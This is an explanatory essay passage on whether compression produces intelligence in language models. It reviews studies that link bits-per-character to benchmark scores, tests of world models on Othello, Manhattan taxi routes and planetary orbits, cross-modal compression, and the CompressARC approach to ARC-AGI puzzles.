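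Critics also cannot easily use AlphaZero as a counterexample while accepting Chollet's definition of intelligence. AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, trained on 4.9 million games, while a person who played ten a day for 50 years would play about 180,000. Chollet would attribute such skill to unlimited data, so under his definition it can't show that intelligence is possible without compression. A critic who does count superhuman Go as intelligence has a counterexample to the strong claim that intelligence requires compression, but must then judge language models by their skills too, regardless of how much text they trained on.

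## Do models that compress better perform better?

Researchers can compare models' test scores with how well the models compress text, whether or not those scores measure intelligence. Huang and colleagues' study of 31 public models established the approach. Later studies mostly agree that, across a wide range of models, those that compress better tend to be more capable. They differ on the shape of the relationship, how often it fails to hold and whether better compression causes the greater ability.

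### The study of 31 models

Huang and colleagues tested base models from many developers, ranging from 1.3 billion to 72 billion weights. They measured ability by average scores on existing benchmarks, and compression by bits per character (BPC) on recent text from the same field as the benchmarks.

| Field | Text to compress | Benchmarks | Correlation of BPC with average score |
|---|---|---|---|
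| Knowledge and common sense | 131 million characters of web pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive | 5 | −0.935 |
| Coding | 98 million characters, mainly Python code, from GitHub | 3 | −0.937 |
| Mathematics | 101 million characters of mathematics papers from arXiv | 4 | −0.953 |

When Huang and colleagues averaged the three fields, the correlation was −0.93, where −1 would put every model exactly on a falling straight line. Scores typically missed the fitted line by about 3 points. The models were unlikely to have trained on the text, because it dated from June to October 2023, the latest available. Every model had the same context window of 1,900 tokens, because a longer window helps a model compress a long document but doesn't help it with a short test question.

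Falcon-7B compressed web text to 0.649 bits per character and averaged 47.9 on the knowledge tests. Llama 2 70B compressed it to 0.527 and averaged 63.1. Between these two models, each reduction of 0.01 bits per character corresponded to about 1.2 more points. The trend also held on each of the 12 benchmarks, with correlations between −0.88 and −0.95. This surprised the researchers, because rewording the prompts alone can change a benchmark score by several points.

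Compression predicts test scores best when the compressed text matches the ability being tested. The correlation was much weaker when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with compression of web pages, or knowledge scores with compression of code. On a test in which models solve mathematics problems by writing short programs, compression of a mixture of code and mathematics papers predicted scores better than compression of either alone. The result is therefore narrower than the study's title, *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, suggests. The study found, for example, that models that compress mathematics papers well tend to be good at mathematics. The researchers also warn that the correlation may not hold for models too weak to show the tested abilities.

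Alibaba's three Qwen models scored above the line in mathematics. To find out why, Huang and colleagues looked at the 20% of tokens in each benchmark question to which a model assigned the lowest probabilities. If even these probabilities are high, the question was probably in the model's training data. The check suggested that the Qwen models had trained on material from two of the benchmarks, including test questions from one of them. Huang and colleagues therefore left the Qwen models out of the mathematics fit, so the −0.953 describes only the remaining models. DeepSeek's coding models also scored above the line. The researchers suspected that private training data resembling the benchmarks was the reason. They could not test this, and kept the DeepSeek models in.

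There are large exceptions even with a correlation this high. Jamba, a 52-billion-weight model, compressed Python better than DeepSeek's 6.7-billion-weight coding model (0.244 bits per character against 0.262), but averaged 35.1 on the coding tests against 46.6. In mathematics, Yi-6B and Llama 1 13B compressed almost equally well, at 0.483 and 0.487 bits per character, but scored 28.0 and 21.3.

More recent open models seem to follow the general pattern. *Information Capacity* (2025) uses text compression to measure how efficient models are for their size. It ranks DeepSeek-V3.1 and GLM-4.5 highest on several data sets, followed by models such as Qwen3, and notes that this agrees with their strong results on other tasks. The ranking changes between English text and code, which again suggests that no single kind of text can measure general ability.

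### A straight line or a curve

*Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* repeated the coding comparison with newer models and at first found no clear correlation, which it attributes to the tests. A base model may be able to solve a problem but write "todo" where the code should go, or format its answer in a way the scoring program cannot read. Other models score too well because their developers mixed question-and-answer examples into the pretraining data.

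The study's remedy is format annealing, in which every model gets the same short course of extra training before the test. The 4,995 coding examples in the course follow the benchmarks' format and contain no placeholders. The researchers drew them from sources the models had probably seen in pretraining, so that the course would teach little besides the format. Training stops once only about 1 per cent of a model's answers on a trial benchmark are empty. Format annealing reduced StarCoder2-3B's empty answers from 136 to one.

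The researchers then tested how well the models could write, repair, explain and predict the behavior of programs in several languages. The logarithm of the average score correlated with BPC at −0.956. In a log-linear relationship like this, each equal reduction in BPC multiplies the score by the same factor instead of adding the same number of points.

A short stretch of such a curve looks straight. Suppose a score doubles with every 0.05 bits saved, from 10 points at 0.40 bits per character to 20 at 0.35, 40 at 0.30 and 80 at 0.25. A straight line between the two ends would predict 33 points at 0.35 instead of 20. But if all the models lie between 0.30 and 0.28, their scores run from 40 to 53, and a straight line across that range stays within about half a point of the curve. Benchmark noise would hide a difference that small. The study suggests that Huang and colleagues saw such a stretch.

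Their published figures don't fit this explanation well. The coding models ranged from Falcon-7B, which scored 8.5 points at 0.393 bits, to DeepSeek's largest coding model, which scored 52.0 at 0.225 bits. Halfway between them, at 0.309 bits, a straight line predicts 30 points and a logarithmic relation predicts 21. The two models closest to that point scored 26.9 and 29.6, both nearer the straight line's prediction. The different models and tests may therefore matter more than the range. The case for the curve also relies on its typical error of 0.057, against 0.115 for a straight line, but these aren't directly comparable because the first is an error in the logarithm of the score and the second is an error in the score itself. Neither shape can continue indefinitely, because no score can exceed 100 per cent.

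### Single tasks and different texts

Averaging over benchmarks hides much of the variation between tasks. Lourie and colleagues found 18 of 46 individual tasks (39 per cent) predictable. On some of the others, scores fell as the loss fell, or rose and then fell. Some showed no trend, and some stayed near chance before jumping. A sudden jump is compatible with the idea that lower loss brings new abilities, but we cannot predict from the losses of small models when the ability will appear.

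The choice of text for measuring loss can also reverse a comparison between models. Lourie and colleagues compared how well models pretrained on two text collections, C4 and RedPajama, answered questions about short passages. The RedPajama models did better at equal loss on C4 text, but the C4 models did better at equal loss on program code. One likely reason is that RedPajama includes code, and training on code lowers a model's loss on code without teaching it much about reading passages.

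Small changes to a test also affect whether scores follow a trend. Scores on a common-sense test varied erratically in one study but followed a clear trend in another, which used more answer choices. In the second study, scores on a set of yes-or-no questions showed no trend because the models' losses were too close together.

*Small-Scale Experiments* relies on a correspondence between loss and capability taken from *LLMs on the Line* by Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025). They found that the pretraining data determined how a model's loss on one text related to its loss on other texts and tasks, while model size had little effect. If the correspondence holds, loss is a good guide to ability among models trained on the same data. Huang and colleagues' models were trained on different data and still lay near one line, perhaps because most developers collect similar web text.

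### Equal loss with unequal ability

*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) shows that two models with equal loss on the same data can differ in ability, so ability doesn't depend only on compression. Most of the networks in the study filled in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. The researchers generated the training text from known rules or from another language model, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss and train networks until their loss was close to that minimum.

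When training continued after the loss had stopped falling, scores on downstream tasks kept rising. Larger networks also did better than smaller ones with nearly the same loss. A network deliberately trained to keep its loss low while becoming bad at the downstream task did worse on that task than a normally trained network of the same design.

Among networks with equal loss, those whose loss rose least when their weights changed slightly performed best. Their weights can be stored with less precision, so these networks have a shorter two-part code. An advocate of compression can therefore argue that Liu and colleagues left out the bits needed to store the weights. Rae, whose prequential code doesn't count the weights, can't make this argument. Under that code, the bits per token stop falling once the loss levels off, yet further training still improved the networks. On real text, no network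 has come close enough to the lowest possible loss to repeat the experiment, so the result may have little relevance to models that could still improve a lot by lowering their loss.

*Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) provides a newer example with realistic models, comparing two network designs trained on program code. EvaByte consistently needed fewer bits per byte than OpenCoder, but the two did equally well on downstream tasks at similar sizes.

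### Which bits a test depends on

Models with different code lengths can score equally on a multiple-choice test because only part of the code length reflects the choice among the listed answers. Suppose a question asks what keeps mold spores out of the lungs, and the right answer is "breathing mask" and the wrong ones are three other pieces of safety equipment. If a model gives the four answers a combined probability of 1/64, divided equally, then encoding the right answer takes 6 bits to narrow the possibilities to those four and 2 more to pick the right one.

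If the model learns that answers like these are usually short noun phrases, their combined probability might rise to 1/16. The correct answer then takes 6 bits to encode instead of 8, but the model is still guessing, so its score doesn't improve. If it instead learns that masks filter air, and gives "breathing mask" half of the combined probability, this saves only 1 bit, but the model answers correctly and its score rises.

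Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, call these two parts of the code length the format term and the decision term. They calculated both for 49 released models, from two collections in which the tokenizer varied, on four benchmarks with two ways of presenting the answers. In all 16 comparisons, the format term accounted for more than half of the difference in code length between tokenizers. When an answer can take many forms, such as different programs that pass the same tests, some bits also go to predicting the exact wording, which doesn't affect the score.

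They also examined 85 versions of one network, trained on the same documents in the same order but with different tokenizers. For each benchmark, they measured bits per byte on its questions and reference answers. The correlation between bits per byte and benchmark score was −0.30 for school mathematics problems, −0.28 and −0.22 for two coding tests, and +0.02 for a test of whether a model prefers grammatical sentences.

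Noise explains part of this weakness. Scores varied 1.2 to 2.4 times as much across tokenizers as between repeated runs. At a ratio of 1.2, even a perfect relationship would produce a correlation of only about 0.55. But the grammar test had the least noise and the weakest correlation. In that test, a model has to give a grammatical sentence a higher probability than its ungrammatical partner, and the code length of the grammatical sentence covers only half of that comparison.

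These results also qualify the usual advice to compare models by bits per character or byte when their tokenizers differ. A tokenizer built from common strings already contains some knowledge of the language. Schaeffer and Koyejo considered untrained models that spread probability evenly over their vocabularies. On one exam benchmark, encoding the correct answer letters took from 4.34 to 10.00 bits per byte, depending on vocabulary size, while accuracy stayed at chance.

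The two studies are compatible because the 85 networks differed far less in overall ability than Huang and colleagues' models. A large gap in compression usually comes with a gap in ability, but a small one may reflect only formatting. Schaeffer and Koyejo conjecture that intelligence is the ability to tell right continuations from plausible wrong ones, and that compression is a good proxy for it only when a model is close to the true distribution of text. Proponents of the compression argument can accept the breathing mask example and reply that predicting formatting better eventually stops lowering the loss, after which only better decisions can lower it. The two sides would then disagree about whether current models have reached that point.

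### Separating compression from its usual companions

The correlation could still come from size and training rather than from compression. Schaeffer and Koyejo show how this can happen using 56 published training runs, across which two measures of loss had a correlation of 0.989. Within individual model sizes, the correlation ranged from −0.61 to +0.48, and when they subtracted each size's average from both measures, the correlation across all the runs fell to 0.057. The original correlation was high only because larger models did better on both measures.

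The same check on Huang and colleagues' published knowledge scores gives mixed results. Among the seven models with 6 or 7 billion weights, the correlation between BPC and score is about −0.8, though much of that comes from Mistral-7B, which has the lowest BPC and the highest score. Among the six largest models, the correlation is only about −0.3, but their scores lie within about 2 points of each other, so noise could hide a relationship. Size therefore doesn't fully explain the link between compression and score, at least for the smaller models. But models of equal size also differ in their training. For instance, Meta trained Llama 2 on more text than Llama 1, and at each comparable size Llama 2 compressed web text better and had a higher average score.

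An experiment could separate these explanations by lowering the loss in several ways. If ability follows the loss regardless of the method, the case for compression is stronger. Lourie and colleagues cite several studies in which models of different sizes, or trained on different amounts of text, tended to perform alike when their losses were equal. But changing the tokenizer altered the code length with little effect on scores, and when Uzunoglu and colleagues improved compression by lengthening the context window, scores on short questions fell.

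A more direct test would keep the network, text and compute fixed and change only how much each token counts in training. One version would give extra weight to tokens that depend on a calculation or an inference, and the other to tokens that depend on spelling and layout. Researchers would then compare versions that had saved the same total number of bits. If total code length matters most, the two should be about equally able. If they differ, the kind of regularity a model has learned matters more.

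Even this would test only part of what Rae and Sutskever claim. They argue that the pressure to compress leads a network to learn useful methods, not that a low loss is useful in itself. Testing that argument would require training the same network on the same text with a different objective. The Image GPT experiments came close to this by replacing next-pixel prediction with filling in hidden pixels. Which objective did better depended on whether the network was evaluated with a linear probe or by fine-tuning all its weights.

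### Compression inside the network

*Learning is Forgetting* measures the information in a network's internal activity rather than the code length of text. It defines complexity as how much information the activity carries about the text the network has read, expressivity as how much it carries about the text to come, and optimality as the ratio of expressivity to complexity. If the activity carries 4 bits about the input and 3 about what follows, the optimality is 0.75. A network that carries 6 bits about the input and the same 3 about what follows has an optimality of 0.5, because it retains more detail that doesn't help with prediction.

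Unlike BPC, optimality measures how little surplus information the network carries, regardless of how well it predicts. A network with 0.5 bits of each kind of information would have a perfect ratio of 1 but still predict very little.

Across 47 open models, optimality had a correlation of 0.52 with the average score on six benchmarks. Complexity alone had a correlation of −0.38, and expressivity alone had almost none. The researchers based these figures on single tokens instead of whole contexts because exact passages rarely repeat. The correlation is much weaker than the one Huang and colleagues found, though the models and tests also differ. It suggests that models that discard irrelevant detail tend to be more capable, but it doesn't confirm that models that produce shorter lossless codes are.

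Another quantity, preference information, predicted scores better. The researchers took pairs of answers and measured how much a network's activity revealed about which one people had preferred. This measure had a correlation of 0.76 with the average score. Unlike optimality, it also predicted how well models follow instructions, such as a request for a particular format or number of words.

### What post-training does to the relationship

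Post-training probably makes a model worse at compressing ordinary text. Suppose a web page lists exam questions without answers. After the first question, a base model might give the start of another question a probability of 1/4, while a model trained to be helpful might give it only 1/64 because an answer is more likely under that model. Encoding the start of the second question would then take the helpful model 6 bits instead of 2, though it would probably do better on the exam. Huang and colleagues left out fine-tuned models for this reason and don't report how much fine-tuning worsens compression.

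Those who think compression produces ability can reconcile this with their view by arguing that a base model has already learned what it needs from pretraining, and post-training teaches it when to use it. Format annealing is a small-scale case, since fewer than 5,000 examples were enough to bring weak scorers closer to the curve. This view also implies that a base model's BPC should predict its scores after post-training. Huang and colleagues cite early evidence for this in mathematics, though only from Llama models. Training on examples of wanted answers also lowers the code length of those answers.

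Critics can reply that compression doesn't measure ability if it gets worse as a model becomes more useful. The strong correlations come from base models, while the models people use have been post-trained. Two developers could start with base models that compress equally well and end up with very different products. The dispute about reasoning is partly about how far reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its pretraining.

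*Learning is Forgetting* offers some evidence for each side. In two model families, post-training could increase preference information while hardly changing complexity, so the broad compression from pretraining seems to survive. In the accompanying essay, *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, Conklin describes post-training as changing the codec, the rule for what to keep and what to discard, with the answer people prefer replacing the next token as the target. On that account, the model compresses about as much as before but keeps different information, and a single number for code length would not show the change.

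## Does compression lead models to the structure behind the data?

A high benchmark score doesn't show whether a model has found the rules that produced its training data. Nobody can write down the rules behind web text, so researchers have trained networks on data with known rules, such as a board game, a street map or the law of gravitation. They then check whether a network that predicts the data well has recovered the rules. Other experiments test whether what a model learns from text helps it compress pictures and sound.

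### The board behind a list of moves

The best-known early case is Othello-GPT. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained transformers on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing them a board or the rules. An Othello move can change the colour of many pieces already on the board, so the list doesn't directly show the current position. The networks learned to predict legal moves, and a probe could read the position from their internal activity. This suggested that predicting moves had led the networks to form a model of the game.

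Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argue that a network can pass tests of whether its moves are legal without having a coherent model of the game. Their example is a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 uses no information about the board, yet on a grid with 1,000 rows its moves are legal in more than 99 per cent of positions, because the columns are seldom full.

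They therefore look at longer continuations. If two lists of moves lead to the same position, a model should accept the same continuations after both. If the lists lead to different positions, it should accept some continuations after one list but not the other. Li's network trained on synthetic games did well on these tests, but the one trained on championship games did badly, even though the two had scored about equally on the older tests. When Vafa and colleagues replaced some of the networks' moves with other legal ones, the network trained on synthetic games still played nearly perfect games, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately.

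In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested how Othello networks adapt to new tasks. They gave every board position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned each network on a few examples. A network that relies on the position should give the same label to any two lists of moves that lead to the same board. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, a pretrained transformer scored 0.70 and an untrained one 0.71. Pretraining also lowered the transformer's score for telling different boards apart, from 0.84 to 0.62. It did raise the first score for other network designs.

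Networks fine-tuned to output the board itself often got squares wrong, but the wrong boards frequently had the same legal moves as the true ones. A plausible explanation is that the training loss at each step depends only on the probabilities for the next move, and a transformer can look back at the whole list of moves whenever a square starts to matter. It may therefore gain little from keeping a complete board.

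### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues (2024) used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They wrote each taxi route as an origin, a destination and a series of directions such as "NE", and trained networks to predict the next direction. One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that would be shortest if the street lengths were slightly different, and a third from random walks. The first had 89 million weights, and the other two had 1.5 billion each.

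All three networks chose a legal next turn almost every time. Given new pairs of origin and destination, they produced valid routes in 96 to 99 per cent of cases, and the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97 per cent of the time. The other tests gave very different results:

| Training routes | Same place treated alike | Different places told apart | Valid routes without detours | With 10% random detours | With 75% random detours |
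|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Nearly shortest | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

A perfect map would score 1 in the second and third columns. The paper calls the measure in the second column "sequence compression", but it isn't a code length. In the detour tests, the researchers replaced some of the network's turns with random legal ones, always leaving a route to the destination.

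They also tried to draw the street map implied by the random-walk network's routes between 6,400 pairs of origins and destinations. The result included streets labeled "NW" that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. For comparison, they drew a map from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate as the network's. This map was much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors could not explain the network's map. The researchers concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the street map.

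A faulty map may add little to the loss. If a network gives 1 per cent of its probability to illegal turns, its loss rises by log2(1/0.99), or about 0.015 bits per turn. Over the 4.7 billion tokens of random-walk data, this would add up to roughly 68 million bits. Encoding a street takes about 27 bits (12.2 for each of its two ends and 3 for its direction), and encoding the whole map takes about 270,000. An ideal compressor would therefore include the map, because it would remove about 250 times as many bits as it added. But gradient descent works from the loss on small batches, where a correct map lowers the loss by only 0.015 bits per token.

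Large language models had similar weaknesses when Vafa and colleagues gave them puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, its answers about which further clues could be true usually differed between the sets. It scored only 0.21 for treating such sets alike.

### Looking inside the taxi network

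Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk network's internal activity and reached a different conclusion. They calculated a pattern for each intersection by taking the average activity there and subtracting the overall average. For 99.6 per cent of the intersections, comparing the network's activity with these patterns identified the taxi's location at least 90 per cent of the time.

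A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the researchers also edited the network's representation of the taxi's location. They chose two intersections next to a destination that required different final turns. While the taxi was at the first, they subtracted that intersection's pattern from the network's activity and added the second's. The network then chose the correct turn for the second intersection in 93 per cent of 200 trials, compared with 8 per cent when they used patterns of random intersections.

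To test whether the network represents streets, they inserted an intersection's pattern, gave the network a direction, and checked which other intersection's pattern grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6 per cent of the streets and in the top five for 93.3 per cent. The network also represents the direction of the destination. With that representation removed, it still made legal turns but was much less able to reach distant destinations.

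Beckmann and colleagues trace the impossible streets to how the network stores its map. It packs the patterns for more than 4,500 intersections into a space of effectively about 250 dimensions, so many of them overlap. When the signal for the current position is weak, the pattern for a wrong intersection can become stronger than the correct pattern, and the network may choose a turn that is legal there but not at the current position. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns, so the network still chooses a legal turn after many of these mistakes.

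The network's signal for the taxi's position weakens most when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 from its destination. Such positions make up 0.1 per cent of those on routes like the training routes, but 5.4 per cent of those in the map-drawing test, where the typical trip was 32 moves long instead of 9. When the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct position, the share of trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and the score for treating the same place alike from 0.52 to 0.69. The network had therefore learned the map but could lose track of the taxi's position.

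The same method reliably identified only 12.7 per cent of intersections in the network trained on shortest routes and 17.1 per cent in the one trained on nearly shortest routes, so Vafa and colleagues' original conclusion still looks right for these two networks. The network trained on nearly shortest routes had less training data than the random-walk network, but the two were the same size, so size can't explain the difference between them.

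Other replies changed the network or its training. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) used a network with 48 narrow layers and only 88 million weights, because depth helps transformers keep track of a changing state. They also chose test trips that needed no longer planning than the training trips, so that a failure would more likely indicate a faulty map. Their method trains a network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. When Beckmann and colleagues compared networks of this shape, a probe could recover 95 per cent of street connections with the extra objective and 82 per cent without it. But success with detours hardly changed, at 78.5 per cent compared with 77.5. Even when trained only to predict the next token, the narrow network did better on detours than the one with 1.5 billion weights,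 which had a success rate of 63.1 per cent.

*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that predicting several tokens at once also makes a network treat the same place more consistently, and that a further change to training improves its handling of detours. These extra objectives are not part of the code length of the routes, so if a network needs them to learn the map properly, compression alone was not enough. The plain random-walk networks show that compression alone can sometimes be enough.

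### Orbits without gravitation

Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts planetary orbits has found Newton's law of gravitation. They simulated 10 million solar systems and recorded the positions of the bodies at regular intervals. They converted each coordinate to one of 7,000 possible values, which served as tokens, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 20 billion tokens. Its predictions on new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, meaning they accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions.

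They then fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force on each planet in our solar system, giving it 1 per cent of the true forces as examples. Its predictions were poor. In a larger test with 10,000 solar systems, they used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find a formula for the predicted forces. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. On one sample of solar systems, symbolic regression instead found a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which ignores distance. It found a different wrong formula for each of five samples. For a model given the true masses, positions and velocities, it found the correct law every time.

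One weakness of the test is that a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit. If Jupiter were half as heavy, it would follow nearly the same path around the Sun, but the force on it would be half as strong. The recorded positions therefore contain hardly any information about the planet's mass, which the rival model received directly. This doesn't explain all of the network's errors, because the positions do show which way the force points and how it should change along an orbit.

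An R² of 0.9999 also doesn't show that the network compressed the orbits nearly as well as possible. It allows a typical error of 1 per cent of the spread in the positions. For coordinates that typically vary by 10 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, that error is about seven of the 7,000 steps, and choosing among seven equally likely values takes 2.8 bits. A program that simulated the orbits exactly would save most of those bits. The network may therefore have compressed these data poorly even if it predicted them well by the usual standards of physics.

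Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute part of the failure to the tokens. A network starts with unrelated representations for all 7,000 values, so it has to learn that value 3,000 lies next to 3,001. The trained network had learned this only partly, and the best simple readout of its token representations recovered the coordinates with an R² of 0.86. Without an accurate representation of position, it could hardly calculate distances or forces.

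They trained new networks on simulated orbits around a single sun, using ordinary numbers instead of tokens. These networks learned to reduce the squared error of the next position, with some noise added to the earlier positions so that they would cope with their own mistakes. (Squared error also corresponds to a code length, if one encodes the errors using a bell curve of fixed width.) What the networks learned depended on how many earlier positions they could see:

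| Positions in view | R² for the shape of the orbit | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

A network given 100 past positions of a planet can fit an ellipse to the path and continue it, much as Kepler described orbits. With only two positions, it has to compute how the planet's motion is changing, which depends on the force. Liu and colleagues call the second kind of network Newtonian. Predictions were more accurate with more positions, because a fitted ellipse is less sensitive to noise. Giving the network fewer positions therefore led it to represent the force but made its predictions worse, much as in Uzunoglu and colleagues' experiment with context windows.

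Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that has learned forces would perform better in situations unlike its training data, but they didn't test this. Their probes show that the force is present in the network's activity, but not that the network uses it. The researchers also had to know what to look for, which would be a serious limitation in a field whose laws are still unknown.

### Compressing pictures with a model of text

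Delétang and colleagues tested whether language models could also compress images and speech. They cut photographs into greyscale patches and speech recordings into pieces, each 2,048 bytes long. According to the paper's abstract, Chinchilla 70B, trained mainly on text, compressed the image patches to 43.4 per cent of their original size and the speech to 16.4 per cent. The paper's results table gives 48.0 and 21.0 per cent. On either set of figures, Chinchilla did better than PNG, a standard image format (58.5 per cent), and FLAC, a standard audio format (30.3 per cent), if the size of its weights is not counted.

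Chinchilla could have learned about each image patch while compressing it, so its results may not be evidence that text, pictures and speech share structure. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, and a model can pick up this pattern from the first few pixels. If it can narrow each pixel down to 16 of the 256 possible values, the pixel takes 4 bits instead of 8, and the patch shrinks to 50 per cent of its original size. This requires no information about trees or faces, or even about whether the numbers come from a picture.

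Delétang and colleagues attribute the result to in-context learning. Compression improved quickly as the model processed more of each piece. Small transformers trained only on Wikipedia, the largest with 3.2 million weights, roughly doubled the size of the image patches. They kept predicting text, and a byte that a model gives a probability of 1/65,536 takes 16 bits to encode instead of 8. Chinchilla may have done better because its much larger and more varied training enabled it to shift its predictions away from text quickly.

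A model can acquire a useful general ability to adapt from text, but that ability isn't necessarily much shared structure in Sutskever's sense, which depends on how many bits training on text saves compared with a good compressor that has never seen text. If a network with no earlier training learned from the image patches as it compressed them, and reduced them to 45 per cent of their original size, Chinchilla's 48 per cent would be no evidence that text had helped. PNG and FLAC are weak substitutes for such a network because they can't learn complicated patterns from the data.

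Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues (2024), in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, tested transfer more directly. They trained small transformers on the raw bytes of text, images and audio, separately and in every combination, and then had them compress a gigabyte of data from other sources. A transformer could beat specialised programs on a type of data it had trained on; one compressed audio to 49 per cent of its original size, compared with 54 per cent for FLAC. The transformers did not beat standard compressors on types of data they had never seen.

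Training on several types of data together made each type compress slightly worse. If the text had contained much that these networks could use for images, adding it should have improved image compression. But the networks were small, and learning text and images together divides their capacity, which could hide a modest benefit. A much larger network might find connections that these could not. Image GPT doesn't settle the question either, because it learned its image features from images.

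### When finding the law saves bits

If a network predicts well without learning the law behind its data, either it did not compress the data well enough or good prediction did not require the law. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing how many bits the law would have saved.

The map of Manhattan saves far more bits on random walks than it takes to encode, and the network trained on those walks did learn it. The map would also save bits on shortest routes, because a program with the map, the street lengths and a search procedure could predict every route. The network trained on shortest routes fell short of that program, but it already found 97 per cent of them. A better map would therefore probably have saved few additional bits, and a low loss alone would not have shown that the network lacked the map.

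The orbits are a better example of data that don't require the deeper law. For a single planet circling a star, Kepler's laws and Newton's give the same positions, so neither compresses the data better than the other. Newton's law would save bits only on more varied data, such as the orbits of planets that noticeably pull on one another. Vafa and colleagues left the pulls between planets out of their simulation because those pulls are small.

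In *Words as Difference Makers* (2026), the philosopher Wolfgang Pietsch gives a reason why varied data matter so much. He argues that language models learn causal structure by a version of the method of difference, in which an experimenter changes one circumstance at a time to see whether the result changes. A model can do something similar if its training text includes many sequences that differ in only a few ways. In the taxi data, for example, random walks reach the same intersection by many different paths, so a network can learn that the path doesn't affect which turns are legal. Shortest routes vary much less in this way, and they give a network no examples of recovering from a detour.

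Pietsch claims only that the structure in text will match the world if developers choose the text well. Web text describes common subjects from many angles, so on those subjects it probably resembles the random walks. Text on a specialised subject that appears in only one kind of document may be more like the shortest routes, and a model could predict those documents well without learning how the subject works.

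When a network fails to learn the law behind its data, advocates of compression can always reply that a better compressor would have found it. To make that claim testable, they would have to calculate beforehand how many bits the law saves, then check whether networks learn it once their loss is low enough. Researchers can do this for a simulated city or solar system, but for web text they know neither the full set of rules nor the lowest possible loss.

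## Does compression yield reasoning on new problems?

A network can learn the streets of a city or the rules of a game from billions of tokens, but someone who meets a new kind of problem may have to work out the rule from only two or three examples. Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to test this ability. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which the same hidden rule turns every input grid into its output grid. The solver gets one more input grid and has two attempts to produce the output. In one puzzle, a green line grows until it meets a red line, turning whenever it hits a wall. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers are little help.

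### Compressing one puzzle at a time

In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Isaac Liao and Albert Gu test whether compression can solve such puzzles without pretraining. Their system, CompressARC, has only 76,000 weights. For each puzzle, it starts from random weights, trains on that puzzle alone to shorten the puzzle's description, and then gives its answer. It solved 20 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles in the original ARC-AGI. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on a contest for solving such puzzles, lists the work as the third-place paper.

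Liao and Gu start from the idea of the shortest program that prints a whole puzzle, reproducing the known grids exactly and filling the missing one in any way. The shortest such program usually fills the missing grid by reusing the rule that shortens the rest. In one puzzle, the colour of a box depends on which side of the grid it is on, with red at the top, blue at the bottom, and so on. With ten possible colours, listing the four side boxes in each of the two example outputs takes 8 × 3.3, or about 27 bits. A table with one colour for each direction takes about 13 bits, and the program can reuse it for the missing grid with no extra bits. Any other colouring of the missing grid would need more bits.

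Nobody can search through all programs, so Liao and Gu's CompressARC considers only programs of one form, in which a neural network turns a block of numbers, z, into a puzzle.

1. For each number in z, the system stores a mean μ and a spread σ, and draws the number at random from a bell curve with that mean and spread.
2. The network turns z into colour probabilities for every cell of every grid, including the missing one.
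3. The system adds the bits needed to encode z to the bits needed to correct the network's guesses for the known grids.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the means, the spreads and the weights to lower this total.
5. After 2,000 rounds, which take about 20 minutes on one graphics card, the system answers with the grids it has produced most often.

The total in step 3 is

bits for z + Σ log2(1/p(known cell))

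The sum over known cells is a code length of the same kind as the pretraining loss. A number in z costs nothing if its mean is 0 and its spread is 1, because the decoder can then draw it from a standard bell curve without being told anything. Otherwise it costs

½ · (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) / ln 2

bits. For instance, a number with a mean of 3 and a spread of 0.1 costs 9.1 bits. Training therefore favours descriptions in which only a few numbers carry information.

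In the coloured-boxes puzzle, the network was copying the lines between the boxes after 50 rounds. By 350 rounds, it was putting the right colours on the right sides. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* reports that z consisted of 18 tables, 14 of which held no information by the end. The other four included the positions of the dividing lines and the colour for each direction, which is roughly how a person would state the rule. Gradient descent did not find this description in some repeat runs, where one of the four necessary tables also lost its information and the network typically failed to find the answer.

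Much of this ability comes from the network's design. Liao and Gu built the network to treat all colours, orientations and orders of examples alike unless z specifies a difference, so it doesn't have to learn that a rule about red squares could also apply to blue ones. Its internal tables have dimensions for colour, direction, row, column and example, so it already had a suitable place to store a match between colours and directions. The design also explains many of the failures. CompressARC can crop a picture, fill in gaps and join dots with lines, but it can't count, rotate a shape or simulate a moving agent. *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (2021) had earlier applied minimum description length to these puzzles, and it also used hand-designed models of the grids.

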